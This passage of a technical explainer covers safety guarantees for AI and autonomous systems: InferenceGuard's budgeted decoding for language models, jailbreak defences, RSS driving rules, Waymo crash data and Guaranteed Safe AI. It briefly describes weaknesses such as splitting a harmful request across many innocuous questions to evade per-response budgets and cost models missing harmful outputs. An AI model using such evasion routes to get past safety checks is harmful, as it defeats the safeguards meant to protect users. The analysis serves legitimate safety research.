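In this MDP, the state is the user's prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, so if the text is "The lift is" and the model chooses "broken", the next state is always "The lift is broken". There are no transition probabilities to learn, unlike in the robot example, where the robot had to learn how often it would slip.

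Two cost functions score the text. The task cost is the negative of a reward for helpfulness and is assigned when the response is complete. The safety cost measures harm and can score a partial response, so the search can drop a harmful response early. Ji and colleagues used neural networks for both.

The paper starts with an ordinary CMDP, which limits the expected total safety cost to a budget d. It then strengthens the constraint so that the total for a response must stay within d almost surely.

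### Tracking the remaining budget

A common way to handle a safety constraint is the Lagrangian method, which adds λ times the safety cost to the task cost and looks for the lowest sum. Ji and colleagues object that it generally requires retraining the model, and that λ is hard to set. For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the model has produced three responses:

| Response | Reward | Safety cost |
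|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 12 |

Response A is the best within the budget, but there is no value of λ for which A is the only best choice. A beats B only if λ is below 2/3 and beats C only if λ is above 2/3.

InferenceGuard adds the remaining budget to the state instead. The idea comes from Sauté RL, a method that Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, and it resembles the almost-sure damage budgets of Castellano and colleagues. The remaining budget z, also called the safety state, starts at d. If the next token has a safety cost of cₜ, the update is

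zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ

With γ = 1, this is subtraction. If a response has used 7 of its 10 units, a token with a cost of 4 takes z from 3 to −1. With γ below 1, later costs count for less, so dividing by γ scales up the remaining budget to match. Ji and colleagues used γ = 0.999, for which an unused budget of 10 grows to about 11.4 after 128 tokens.

The method then replaces the task cost with

- the original task cost, if z > 0
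- +∞, if z ≤ 0.

This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, much as the logarithm of the damage signal did for the barrier learner. It also rules out every response when the budget is exactly zero, because z then starts at zero. A designer who wants no harm at all therefore needs a budget slightly above zero.

Ji and colleagues also assume that safety costs are never negative, so the remaining budget can't increase during a response. But their results include negative average costs. If the program uses negative scores unchanged, a long, polite opening could increase the budget enough to offset a harmful passage later.

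### What the theorem proves

The safety theorem states that if an optimal policy for the unconstrained problem has a finite expected cost, then it stays within the budget almost surely and is also optimal for the constrained problem. The proof uses the same argument as the one for the barrier learner, that any chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite.

The finite-cost condition requires some response to fit the budget. This is usually plausible, since a model can write a short refusal, but it depends on how the cost function scores refusals.

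For efficiency, Ji and colleagues wanted a small network to guide the search by reading the language model's internal state instead of the text. They prove in a second theorem that an optimal policy based on the internal state is also optimal for the text, assuming that the internal state determines the costs and what happens next. Since a program can't use an infinite penalty, they replace it with a large number n and show that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows.

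An almost-sure guarantee means less here than it did for the robot. The robot's floor could behave unpredictably, whereas the only randomness in this MDP is in the model's choice of tokens. A program can check the total cost of the finished response before showing it, and substitute a standard refusal if the total is over budget. As long as the refusal itself fits the budget, every response the user sees will too. It is harder to find a response that is also helpful.

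Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one". Their theorem gives a probability of exactly one, but only for the optimal policy. A probability approaching one would describe a search that improves as it draws more samples, which is of little use to users unless they know how many samples are enough.

### From the theorem to a search

Finding the optimal policy exactly would mean comparing an astronomical number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion texts of two tokens. InferenceGuard therefore uses a form of beam search, which works on several partial responses at once:

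1. The language model writes N continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. The program scores them and keeps the best quarter.
3. The model continues from those, and the process repeats up to a limit of 128 tokens.
4. The program returns the response with the best score.

If a finished response is within the budget, its score is its task cost; otherwise, its score is the penalty n. For an unfinished response, the program can apply the cost functions to the partial text. It can also use a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters that predicts whether the finished response will be within the budget and what its task cost will be. If the predicted chance of staying within the budget is 0.5 or less, the partial response gets the penalty.

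To train the critic, Ji and colleagues had the language model write five responses to each training prompt and recorded how each one ended. The critic therefore predicts what the unguided model would do, while the theorem concerns the best possible continuation. If 70% of the model's own endings to a partial response would exceed the budget, the critic would probably reject that response, even though the search might have found an ending within the budget.

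If no continuation in a block passes, the program tries again and forbids each token in a failed continuation from appearing in the same position. In the experiments, it made at most two attempts per block. On the last attempt, the program keeps the best continuations even if none passes, so it can return an over-budget response. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for reaching a safe solution leaves out how many samples this would take.

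### Results on two models

In the 2025 version, Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did. Both models have seven billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety research dataset with 37,400 training samples and 3,400 test samples. One neural network scored helpfulness and another scored harm. A response counted as safe if its total safety cost was at most 10.

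Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard with several other ways of steering a model's output. Best-of-N generates N complete responses and picks one. Ordinary beam search works block by block but doesn't avoid tokens that have already failed. They tested both with a Lagrangian penalty and with the tracked budget. ARGS chooses one token at a time according to a score. The table shows the average reward and the percentage of safe responses at each method's safest setting.

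| Method | Alpaca reward | Alpaca safe | Beaver reward | Beaver safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6.15 | 29.5% | 5.83 | 75.9% |
| Best-of-N, Lagrangian | 5.25 | 54.2% | 6.61 | 85.8% |
| Beam search, Lagrangian | 6.69 | 52.4% | 8.63 | 87.4% |
| Best-of-N, tracked budget | 7.78 | 65.7% | 9.01 | 97.8% |
| Beam search, tracked budget | 8.69 | 61.8% | 10.31 | 97.4% |
| ARGS with cost model | 0.19 | 81.6% | 0.01 | 98.4% |
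| InferenceGuard | 7.08 | 88.1% | 10.26 | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 10.27 | 100% |

InferenceGuard had the highest safety rate on both models. On Beaver, this reduced reward very little, but on Alpaca, beam search with a tracked budget got clearly more reward. With the critic, InferenceGuard took 71 seconds per response on Alpaca and 39 on Beaver, compared with about one second for either model alone.

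The tracked budget seems to work better than the Lagrangian penalty, although the comparison used λ = 5 almost throughout. On Alpaca, best-of-N with λ = 10 and 500 samples did only slightly better than with λ = 5. Its average safety cost was −1.44, lower than InferenceGuard's −1.01 with the critic, yet only 54% of its responses were within the budget. As with the expected-cost constraints earlier, many responses exceeded the limit despite a low average.

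Drawing more samples may not be enough on its own. Best-of-N with a tracked budget should pick a response within the budget whenever it has one, but with 500 samples it still failed on 34% of the Alpaca prompts. The model probably produced no acceptable response to those prompts in 500 attempts. InferenceGuard did much better with 128 samples per block. Ji and colleagues say it beats ordinary beam search, which is "blind to its previous mistakes", because it learns from failed attempts.

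The theorem concerns the optimal policy, but InferenceGuard users get the approximate search that the experiment tested. The 91% on Alpaca is therefore consistent with the theorem. If the test covered all 3,400 prompts, about 300 responses were over budget. A final check would have caught these and replaced them with a standard refusal, making the system somewhat less helpful.

The 100% result on Beaver also doesn't establish a probability of one. By the rule of three, 3,400 responses without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.09%. At a million similar prompts a day, that bound still allows almost 900 over-budget responses.

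### An unknown cost function

For most of the methods described so far, the designer knew what harm was and the agent could observe it. The robot's owner doesn't know how likely a fall is, but everyone can see when the robot has fallen. In text generation, the text each token will produce is known exactly, but the program has only the cost model's score to indicate whether that text is harmful.

More data reduces uncertainty about dynamics. The barrier learner, for example, eventually discovers a slippery floor because the robot falls on it. But if a cost model gives a dangerous answer a score of zero, generating that answer a million times won't change the score. SafeOpt also works with an unknown function, but its measurements are noisy readings of the true value, so the errors can average out. A cost model's errors may not average out, because it can make the same mistake every time.

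Sampling more responses can even make such mistakes more frequent. Suppose that for some prompt the language model writes 99 harmful responses for every harmless one, and the cost model approves every harmless response but also 1% of the harmful ones. A single response then has about a 1% chance of being both harmful and approved. Out of 10,000 responses, however, the cost model approves about 100 harmless ones and 99 harmful ones, so a program that keeps sampling until it gets an approved response will show the user a harmful one about half the time. If the program instead picks the approved response with the highest reward, it may show harmful ones more often, since a harmful answer that does what the user asked can look more helpful than a refusal.

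The experiments couldn't detect this problem, because Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and measure the safety rate. A harmful response that the cost model missed would count as safe. The dataset, the cost model and Beaver come from the same research project, so they may share blind spots. The main measures were reward, cost, safety rate and time, none of which involved a human rating. The 100% therefore means that the cost model classed the search's response to every test prompt as safe, and human judges might have given a different figure.

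Poor answers can also get good safety scores. ARGS with the cost model was the safest method on Beaver apart from InferenceGuard's two versions, but its average reward was almost zero. Ji and colleagues explain that most of its answers were very short to avoid breaking the constraint. The examples they print ramble and break off without answering the question. One of InferenceGuard's refusals on Alpaca is in broken English, perhaps because the program had blocked the more natural wording.

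Adding up costs over a response can reject a long answer and pass a shorter, more dangerous one. Ignoring discounting, a rambling answer of 120 tokens with a cost of 0.1 per token totals 12 and fails, while a concise answer of 20 tokens with a cost of 0.4 per token totals 8 and passes. The theorem assumes that harm accumulates this way, which is a judgement about people.

### Text and its consequences

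Even a cost model that agreed with every human judge would score only the prompt and the response. The response's consequences also depend on who reads it and what they do with it.

One of the test prompts asks for the most effective way to use drugs without becoming addicted. With the critic, InferenceGuard answers that it is best not to use drugs at all and that there are other ways to manage stress. That may be good advice for a teenager thinking of trying heroin, but it could harm a patient recovering from surgery who is worried about prescribed painkillers and stops taking them. Another method advises keeping to the recommended dosage under medical supervision, which would help the patient more. The two readers could type the same words, so the MDP would contain the same state for both.

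The budget also resets with each response. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison might ask ten questions about storage, temperature and equipment, each with a harmless answer. All ten responses could be within the budget even though together they give the person what they need. A designer could carry the remaining budget over from one response to the next, but the person could still open a new account or ask a different model.

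The dynamics are known while the model writes the text, but not once a person or system acts on it. A full MDP of the consequences would have to include the reader's knowledge, intentions and later actions, and its transition probabilities would be unknown. The same is true for a language model agent that acts through tools, since its commands can change a database or send money as soon as it issues them.

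### Stated limits and later methods

Ji and colleagues say that InferenceGuard does not remove all risks, such as adversarial manipulation and emergent biases. They believe the method could in principle extend to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but they leave it to future work to analyse whether the guarantee still holds. The proof of the safety theorem works for any prompt because it concerns only the cost function. A jailbreak could still defeat the method in practice if it made acceptable responses too rare for the search to find, or if it caused errors in the cost model, which also takes the prompt as input.

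*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Lagrangian method that Ji and colleagues had rejected. *Safety Game* (2026) treats the choice between safe but uninformative answers and helpful but risky ones as a two-player game, and solves it with linear programming while the model is running. This method needs no access to the model's internals.

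Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) deal with jailbreaks directly in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Their method makes small random changes to the prompt's embeddings, tests which changes lead to a less harmful response, and adjusts the embeddings in that direction. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words. Saglam and Kalogerias measure harm with OpenAI's Moderation API, an online service that scores text in 13 categories, and take the highest score.

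They tested five models with between one and 20 billion parameters on 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts and 400 direct ones, and report that the method removed nearly all flagged responses, usually within two adjustments. They present this as an experimental result, not a guarantee. Their analysis of the adjustments assumes that the harm score changes smoothly with the embeddings, which they say nobody can verify by querying the system. They also count flagged responses with the same API that guided the adjustments, so a harmful response that the API misses would again count as safe.

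## Self-driving cars: formal driving rules and road evidence

A self-driving car can't undo a bad manoeuvre, and the outcome depends partly on other drivers. Engineers now have two main kinds of evidence for arguing that such a car is safe: proofs that it follows rules that prevent certain crashes, and crash counts from millions of miles of driving.

### A rule for following another car

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. The rules formalise five pieces of common sense:

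1. Don't hit a car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

A car can use any planner with RSS, including one trained by reinforcement learning. The rules only limit what the planner may do, so they work like the safety filters described earlier.

The first rule depends on a safe following distance. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes at up to B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder until it stops. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is u, the gap must be at least

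d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. For example, let both cars travel at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers up to 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s.
- It then needs 21.5²/8 = 57.8 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m.

The rear car therefore needs a gap of about 43 m. Comparing the stopping points is enough because, once the front car is slower, the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped.

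When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. During the response time, its acceleration may not exceed a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it may not set off again while the gap is too small.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. The following car sets off only when the gap is safe. The gap must fall below d before any collision, and d is long enough for the proper response to prevent it. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument then applies to the next stretch of driving.

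In traffic, the car works out an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the lowest. This wouldn't work if the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because the car in front might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave a machine-checked proof that cars obeying the rule for following another car don't collide along the direction of travel. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

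### A promise not to cause crashes

A car that follows RSS can still be in a crash. When other cars surround it on a highway, it can't stop one of them from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that the only way to avoid this situation is to stay in the parking lot. They base their standard on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The car should never cause a crash and should be able to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. If all road users followed the rules and kept within the assumed limits, there would be no crashes.

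Within the model, this promise has no failure probability δ. SageDynX, described earlier, could protect every state because no disturbance exceeded a known size. RSS similarly assumes that other drivers brake no harder than 8 m/s², which is not a physical limit. The table shows how the required gap at 20 m/s depends on such assumptions.

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Values in the example | 43 m |
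| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m |
| Own braking only 3 m/s² | 62 m |

Assuming that the front car may stop instantly would cover every possible braking system, but it would cut the capacity of a lane at 20 m/s from about 1,500 cars an hour to about 1,000, if each car is 5 m long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose reasonable values, because the rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake. A regulator can decide who is responsible when the front car brakes at 10 m/s², but that decision doesn't lengthen the gap between the cars.

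### What happens outside the assumptions

Suppose the car keeps its 43 m gap, but a wet road limits its braking to 3 m/s². In the worst case allowed by the other assumptions, it hits the stationary front car at about 11 m/s (24 mph). If its own brakes work as assumed but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is about 5 m too short and the impact speed can reach about 6 m/s. A sensor that overstates the gap by 5 m has the same effect, even if both cars brake as the theorem assumes.

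The proof of the car-following rule assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately, with a probabilistic guarantee. They aim for at most one fatality per billion hours of driving and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensing. That figure depends on having at least two independent systems that can each detect any object.

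If two systems each fail in one hour out of 32,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, about 95,000 hours without a failure would support the one-in-32,000 figure for each system. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects both systems, such as dense fog, they fail together about 30 times as often as the target allows.

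The proof also doesn't cover hardware faults or software bugs. Engineers call protection against them functional safety, and the car industry has a standard for it, ISO 26262. RSS concerns nominal safety, which means making safe decisions when the equipment works. A car needs both, since perfectly reliable equipment can still carry out a dangerous decision.

Later researchers have addressed some of these gaps. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, refers to studies that add perception uncertainty to RSS and others that calibrate its parameters on human driving records. Calibration can show how often drivers exceed a proposed limit, but it can't show that they never will.

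### How many miles would be enough

A developer could ignore the rules inside the car and count crashes instead. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how many miles this would take. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher.

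Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years, or about 275 million miles, without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If one fatality occurs, the same level of confidence takes about 435 million miles. Estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

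Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the human fatality rate too weak a target. They think society will expect machines to be 1,000 times safer, and they estimate that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles of driving. Demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take more, about 90 billion miles without a fatality.

They also object that changing a single line of planning code could introduce a new failure, so the count would have to start again. A simulator doesn't solve this problem, because it may predict one driving policy's crash rate accurately and still be wrong about the next policy's if, for instance, the new one occasionally moves strangely and confuses human drivers in a way nobody modelled.

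Mileage evidence also comes late. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many of them were on the road. Other road users bear the risk while the data accumulate.

### The driverless record

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor, Waymo, now runs a driverless taxi service and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the 275 million in the calculation. But Waymo says this is still too few for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them as a separate category.

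Less severe outcomes are common enough to compare with human driving. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The 95% reduction implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with 15 compared with an expected 404. There were 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

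The method behind these figures has passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied it to 56.7 million miles, with human benchmarks built from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The newer totals come from Waymo's own website, but Waymo publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the analysis.

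Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal. They started from crash reports that federal rules require from operators. Many described trivial contacts, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Across all operators, only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes passed or possibly passed this test. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

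| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall 68% reduction is well established for these cars and places, but the cyclist figure depends on only three crashes. There were no fatal crashes, but the human rate would have produced only about one, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

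The choice of benchmark also affects the estimated reduction in injury crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo increases the police figures to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues cover the wider urban area and make neither adjustment. Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers under either benchmark, with an estimated reduction of 90% under Waymo's and about 76% under Teoh and colleagues'. The two studies also cover different periods.

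### Crashes and responsibility

These data show how a promise not to cause crashes differs from a low crash rate. Waymo's published totals include every crash, regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, or about one such crash per five million miles. A car that met the RSS promise would have none of these 10 crashes but could still have the other 54. The data don't test the RSS theorem itself, because they describe Waymo's cars and not a system known to follow Mobileye's rules.

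Insurance claims are another imperfect measure of responsibility. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers overall, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

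Crash reports can be a poor guide to who hit whom, because operators write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify reports from all US operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the written accounts. Jang therefore used the contact points. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal.

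A car that brakes abruptly could produce a low ratio by getting hit from behind more often. It could follow the first RSS rule and still make the road more dangerous. Jang found no sign of this in the data, and Teoh and colleagues' estimated rate of being hit from behind is below the human rate, although its interval just includes no difference.

Injury figures for driverless and human-driven cars are hard to compare because driverless cars can be empty, which leaves fewer people to get hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between the share of driverless crashes that cause injury and the share of human-driven crashes that do. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen by about as much as crashes that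 cause injury.

### One operator's record

A low crash rate for one fleet is weak evidence about another's safety. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests included deliberately assessed behaviours but no ordinary taxi trips, so the results are only loosely comparable with Waymo's.

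Nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for most other fleets, because operators must report crashes but not mileage. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample. Without Cruise's mileage, they couldn't tell whether that was high or low for the distance driven.

Neither Waymo comparison covers freeways, and the cities involved have little snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects average driving rather than careful driving.

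Most of Waymo's results also combine miles driven with different versions of its software. If a new version doubled the injury-crash rate, it would cause about seven extra injury crashes over its first 10 million miles, raising the fleet's total since the start by only about 4%. Waymo acknowledges that dividing the data by version would weaken the statistics. It relies on a separate assessment before each release and uses the crash record afterwards to check that the assessment works.

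### Safety "modulo assumptions"

Some researchers prefer to call a result like RSS "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning that safety is proven provided the assumptions hold, because any of them can fail. They want each proof to list its assumptions explicitly, and they would measure progress by how far later work can shorten that list.

Supporters of formal guarantees for cars argue that a useful guarantee doesn't have to cover everything, just as we call people safe drivers even though somebody else could crash into them. Engineers could verify the basic software, measure how often the sensors fail and add the RSS rules, which would give a known limit on the risk from each part.

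Critics reply that the difficult step is showing that the model matches real roads. A car may misread the layout of a junction, or meet a pedestrian who behaves in a way the model excludes. No known method guarantees that its sensors will recognise a kind of object they have never encountered. Some also doubt that a simple, provable filter around a learned driver can be permissive enough for the car to drive well. The word "cause" is also open to dispute, since if a car slides on ice, the responsibility might lie with the car or with a city that failed to salt the road.

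The label is accurate, but it doesn't show how likely the assumptions are to hold. The chance that an RSS car causes a crash is at most the sum of the chances that each assumption fails. If the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit once in a million hours while the gap is at its minimum, better sensors can't bring this bound below one in a million hours. The proof is still useful because some assumptions are much easier to test than the car's fatality rate. An engineer can measure stopping distances on a wet track in an afternoon, but testing the fatality rate would require an infeasible 90 billion miles of driving before launch.

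### Checking the assumptions on the road

Operators first restrict the car to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it may drive, such as certain streets and types of weather. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a deployed car must also keep checking whether the conditions under which engineers validated it still hold. If visibility gets worse or sensor readings become less certain, the car has to detect the change and determine how it affects safe driving.

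In the earlier example, a car that detects a wet road can lower its assumed braking from 4 to 3 m/s². It then needs a gap of 62 m instead of 43 m, so it has to drop back, or stay 43 m behind while both cars slow to about 16 m/s. The theorem doesn't apply until it has done one of these, so it needs to detect the wet road before it has to brake hard. The limit on the front car's braking is harder to monitor because the rear car can detect that the limit was wrong only when the front car exceeds it, and by then the gap may already be too short.

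*Slow Down, Move Over* derives such checks from the proof itself. Its monitors compare a simulated car's movements with the formal model and report any disagreement, so that researchers can correct the model. The monitors find errors only in situations the simulation includes.

Waymo's cars can also ask a human for more information in unusual situations, as the delivery robot asked the porter. Before each software release, the company prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

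Safety checks after release depend on the crash data. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues had to remove duplicate reports and read hundreds of accounts by hand, which will become impractical as fleets grow. They recommend that operators report mileage by month and location, state whether a human or the automation was in control just before impact, and distinguish remote driving from remote advice. Regulators could then see a change in a fleet's crash rate without waiting years for a special study.

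## Guaranteed Safe AI and frontier AI agents

The RSS rules use only the positions, speeds and braking limits of nearby cars. A frontier AI agent, which runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models, may write software, send messages and order laboratory supplies. It can cause harm in many more ways than a car can, and nobody has a short list of quantities to check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues nevertheless argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of powerful AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee and state its assumptions.

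Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI don't think tests alone can guarantee safety. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Proponents compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

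### Three components and their grades

The proposal combines three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the AI system's output.
- **A safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or a bound that other people can check.

The delivery robot's shield had all three. The floor plan with its possible slides was the world model, "never enter the stairwell" was the specification, and the backwards calculation from the stairwell served as the verifier. Under Guaranteed Safe AI, as with a shield, the AI system can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a separate world model to be easier to understand than the system's own reasoning in many domains, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing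 it well.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives three grades from each scale.

| Component | Lowest grade | Intermediate grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no explicit model | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
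| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a bound on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier strong enough only at grade 8 or above. Grade 8 requires a measure of how much a finite search has left unchecked. A grade 6 search has the same weakness as the barrier learner, which eventually finds every danger but provides no way to tell when it has found them all.

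A high grade for one component doesn't make up for a low grade for another. If the world model is a trained black-box simulator, which is grade 1, even a perfect proof applies only to the simulator.

The specification can be just as hard to get right. A rule against "harmful" advice needs a definition of harm, and a measurable substitute may stop matching real harm once a capable system optimises for it. Narrower rules are easier to write, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted locations.

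### Where the unknown world comes in

The proof holds in the world model, so unknown dynamics affect the guarantee through any difference between the model and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the agent is safe for n steps in the model. Then

P(the agent is safe for n steps in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

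With ε = 0.0001, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but 37% for 10,000. A guarantee of 99% over 10,000 steps needs an ε of about one in a million. The verifier can't supply ε because it works only with the model, so somebody has to estimate ε from evidence about the world.

A designer can reduce the risk of error by using weaker assumptions in the model. Suppose the delivery robot shares a corridor with people. The owner can't predict where each person will walk, but can assume that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second and require the proof to hold for every path within that limit. If the robot needs half a second and half a metre to stop, and brakes whenever somebody comes within 1.5 metres, nobody can touch it before it has stopped. Computer scientists call this kind of model nondeterministic. It gives a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them, and the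 verifier has to check them all.

If the set includes everything that can happen, the model is an over-approximation, like the conservative abstraction behind a shield. The set must also be narrow enough to leave the agent something useful to do. In the corridor, the guarantee fails if somebody runs at 5 metres per second. The owner can raise the limit to 5, but the robot must then brake when anyone is within 3 metres, so it would hardly move in a busy corridor.

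Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the world while the system runs and switching to a trustworthy backup system if observations contradict the model. They suggest that an agent could act for a limited period and then need a new proof. This keeps n small for each proof, but the risks of successive periods still add up.

### Bounding harm with a Bayesian posterior

A designer can let the agent learn from data which models of the world are plausible, instead of setting fixed ranges. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to bound the chance that a proposed action causes harm.

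The agent starts with a list of theories. Each theory gives a probability for the data and a chance that the action causes harm. After each observation, the agent updates the weight of each theory by Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot has four theories about a ramp. The theories started with equal weights and now have the following weights.

| Theory | Current weight | Chance of harm on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
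| A | 0.900 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.9 |

The weighted average is about 0.005, so an owner who accepts a risk of 0.02 would let the robot proceed. But if theory C is correct, the true risk is 0.3. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can overrule that member, but the committee's highest risk estimate is never below the true risk.

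They consider only theories that are still credible, because relying on the most pessimistic theory would block almost everything. They rank the theories by weight. A theory stays in the credible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. With α = 0.05, only A and B stay, and their highest risk is 0.01. With α = 0.002, C stays too, and the highest risk is 0.3.

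The theorem determines which α is small enough. If

α < δ × (initial weight of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every action at every step:

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any credible theory

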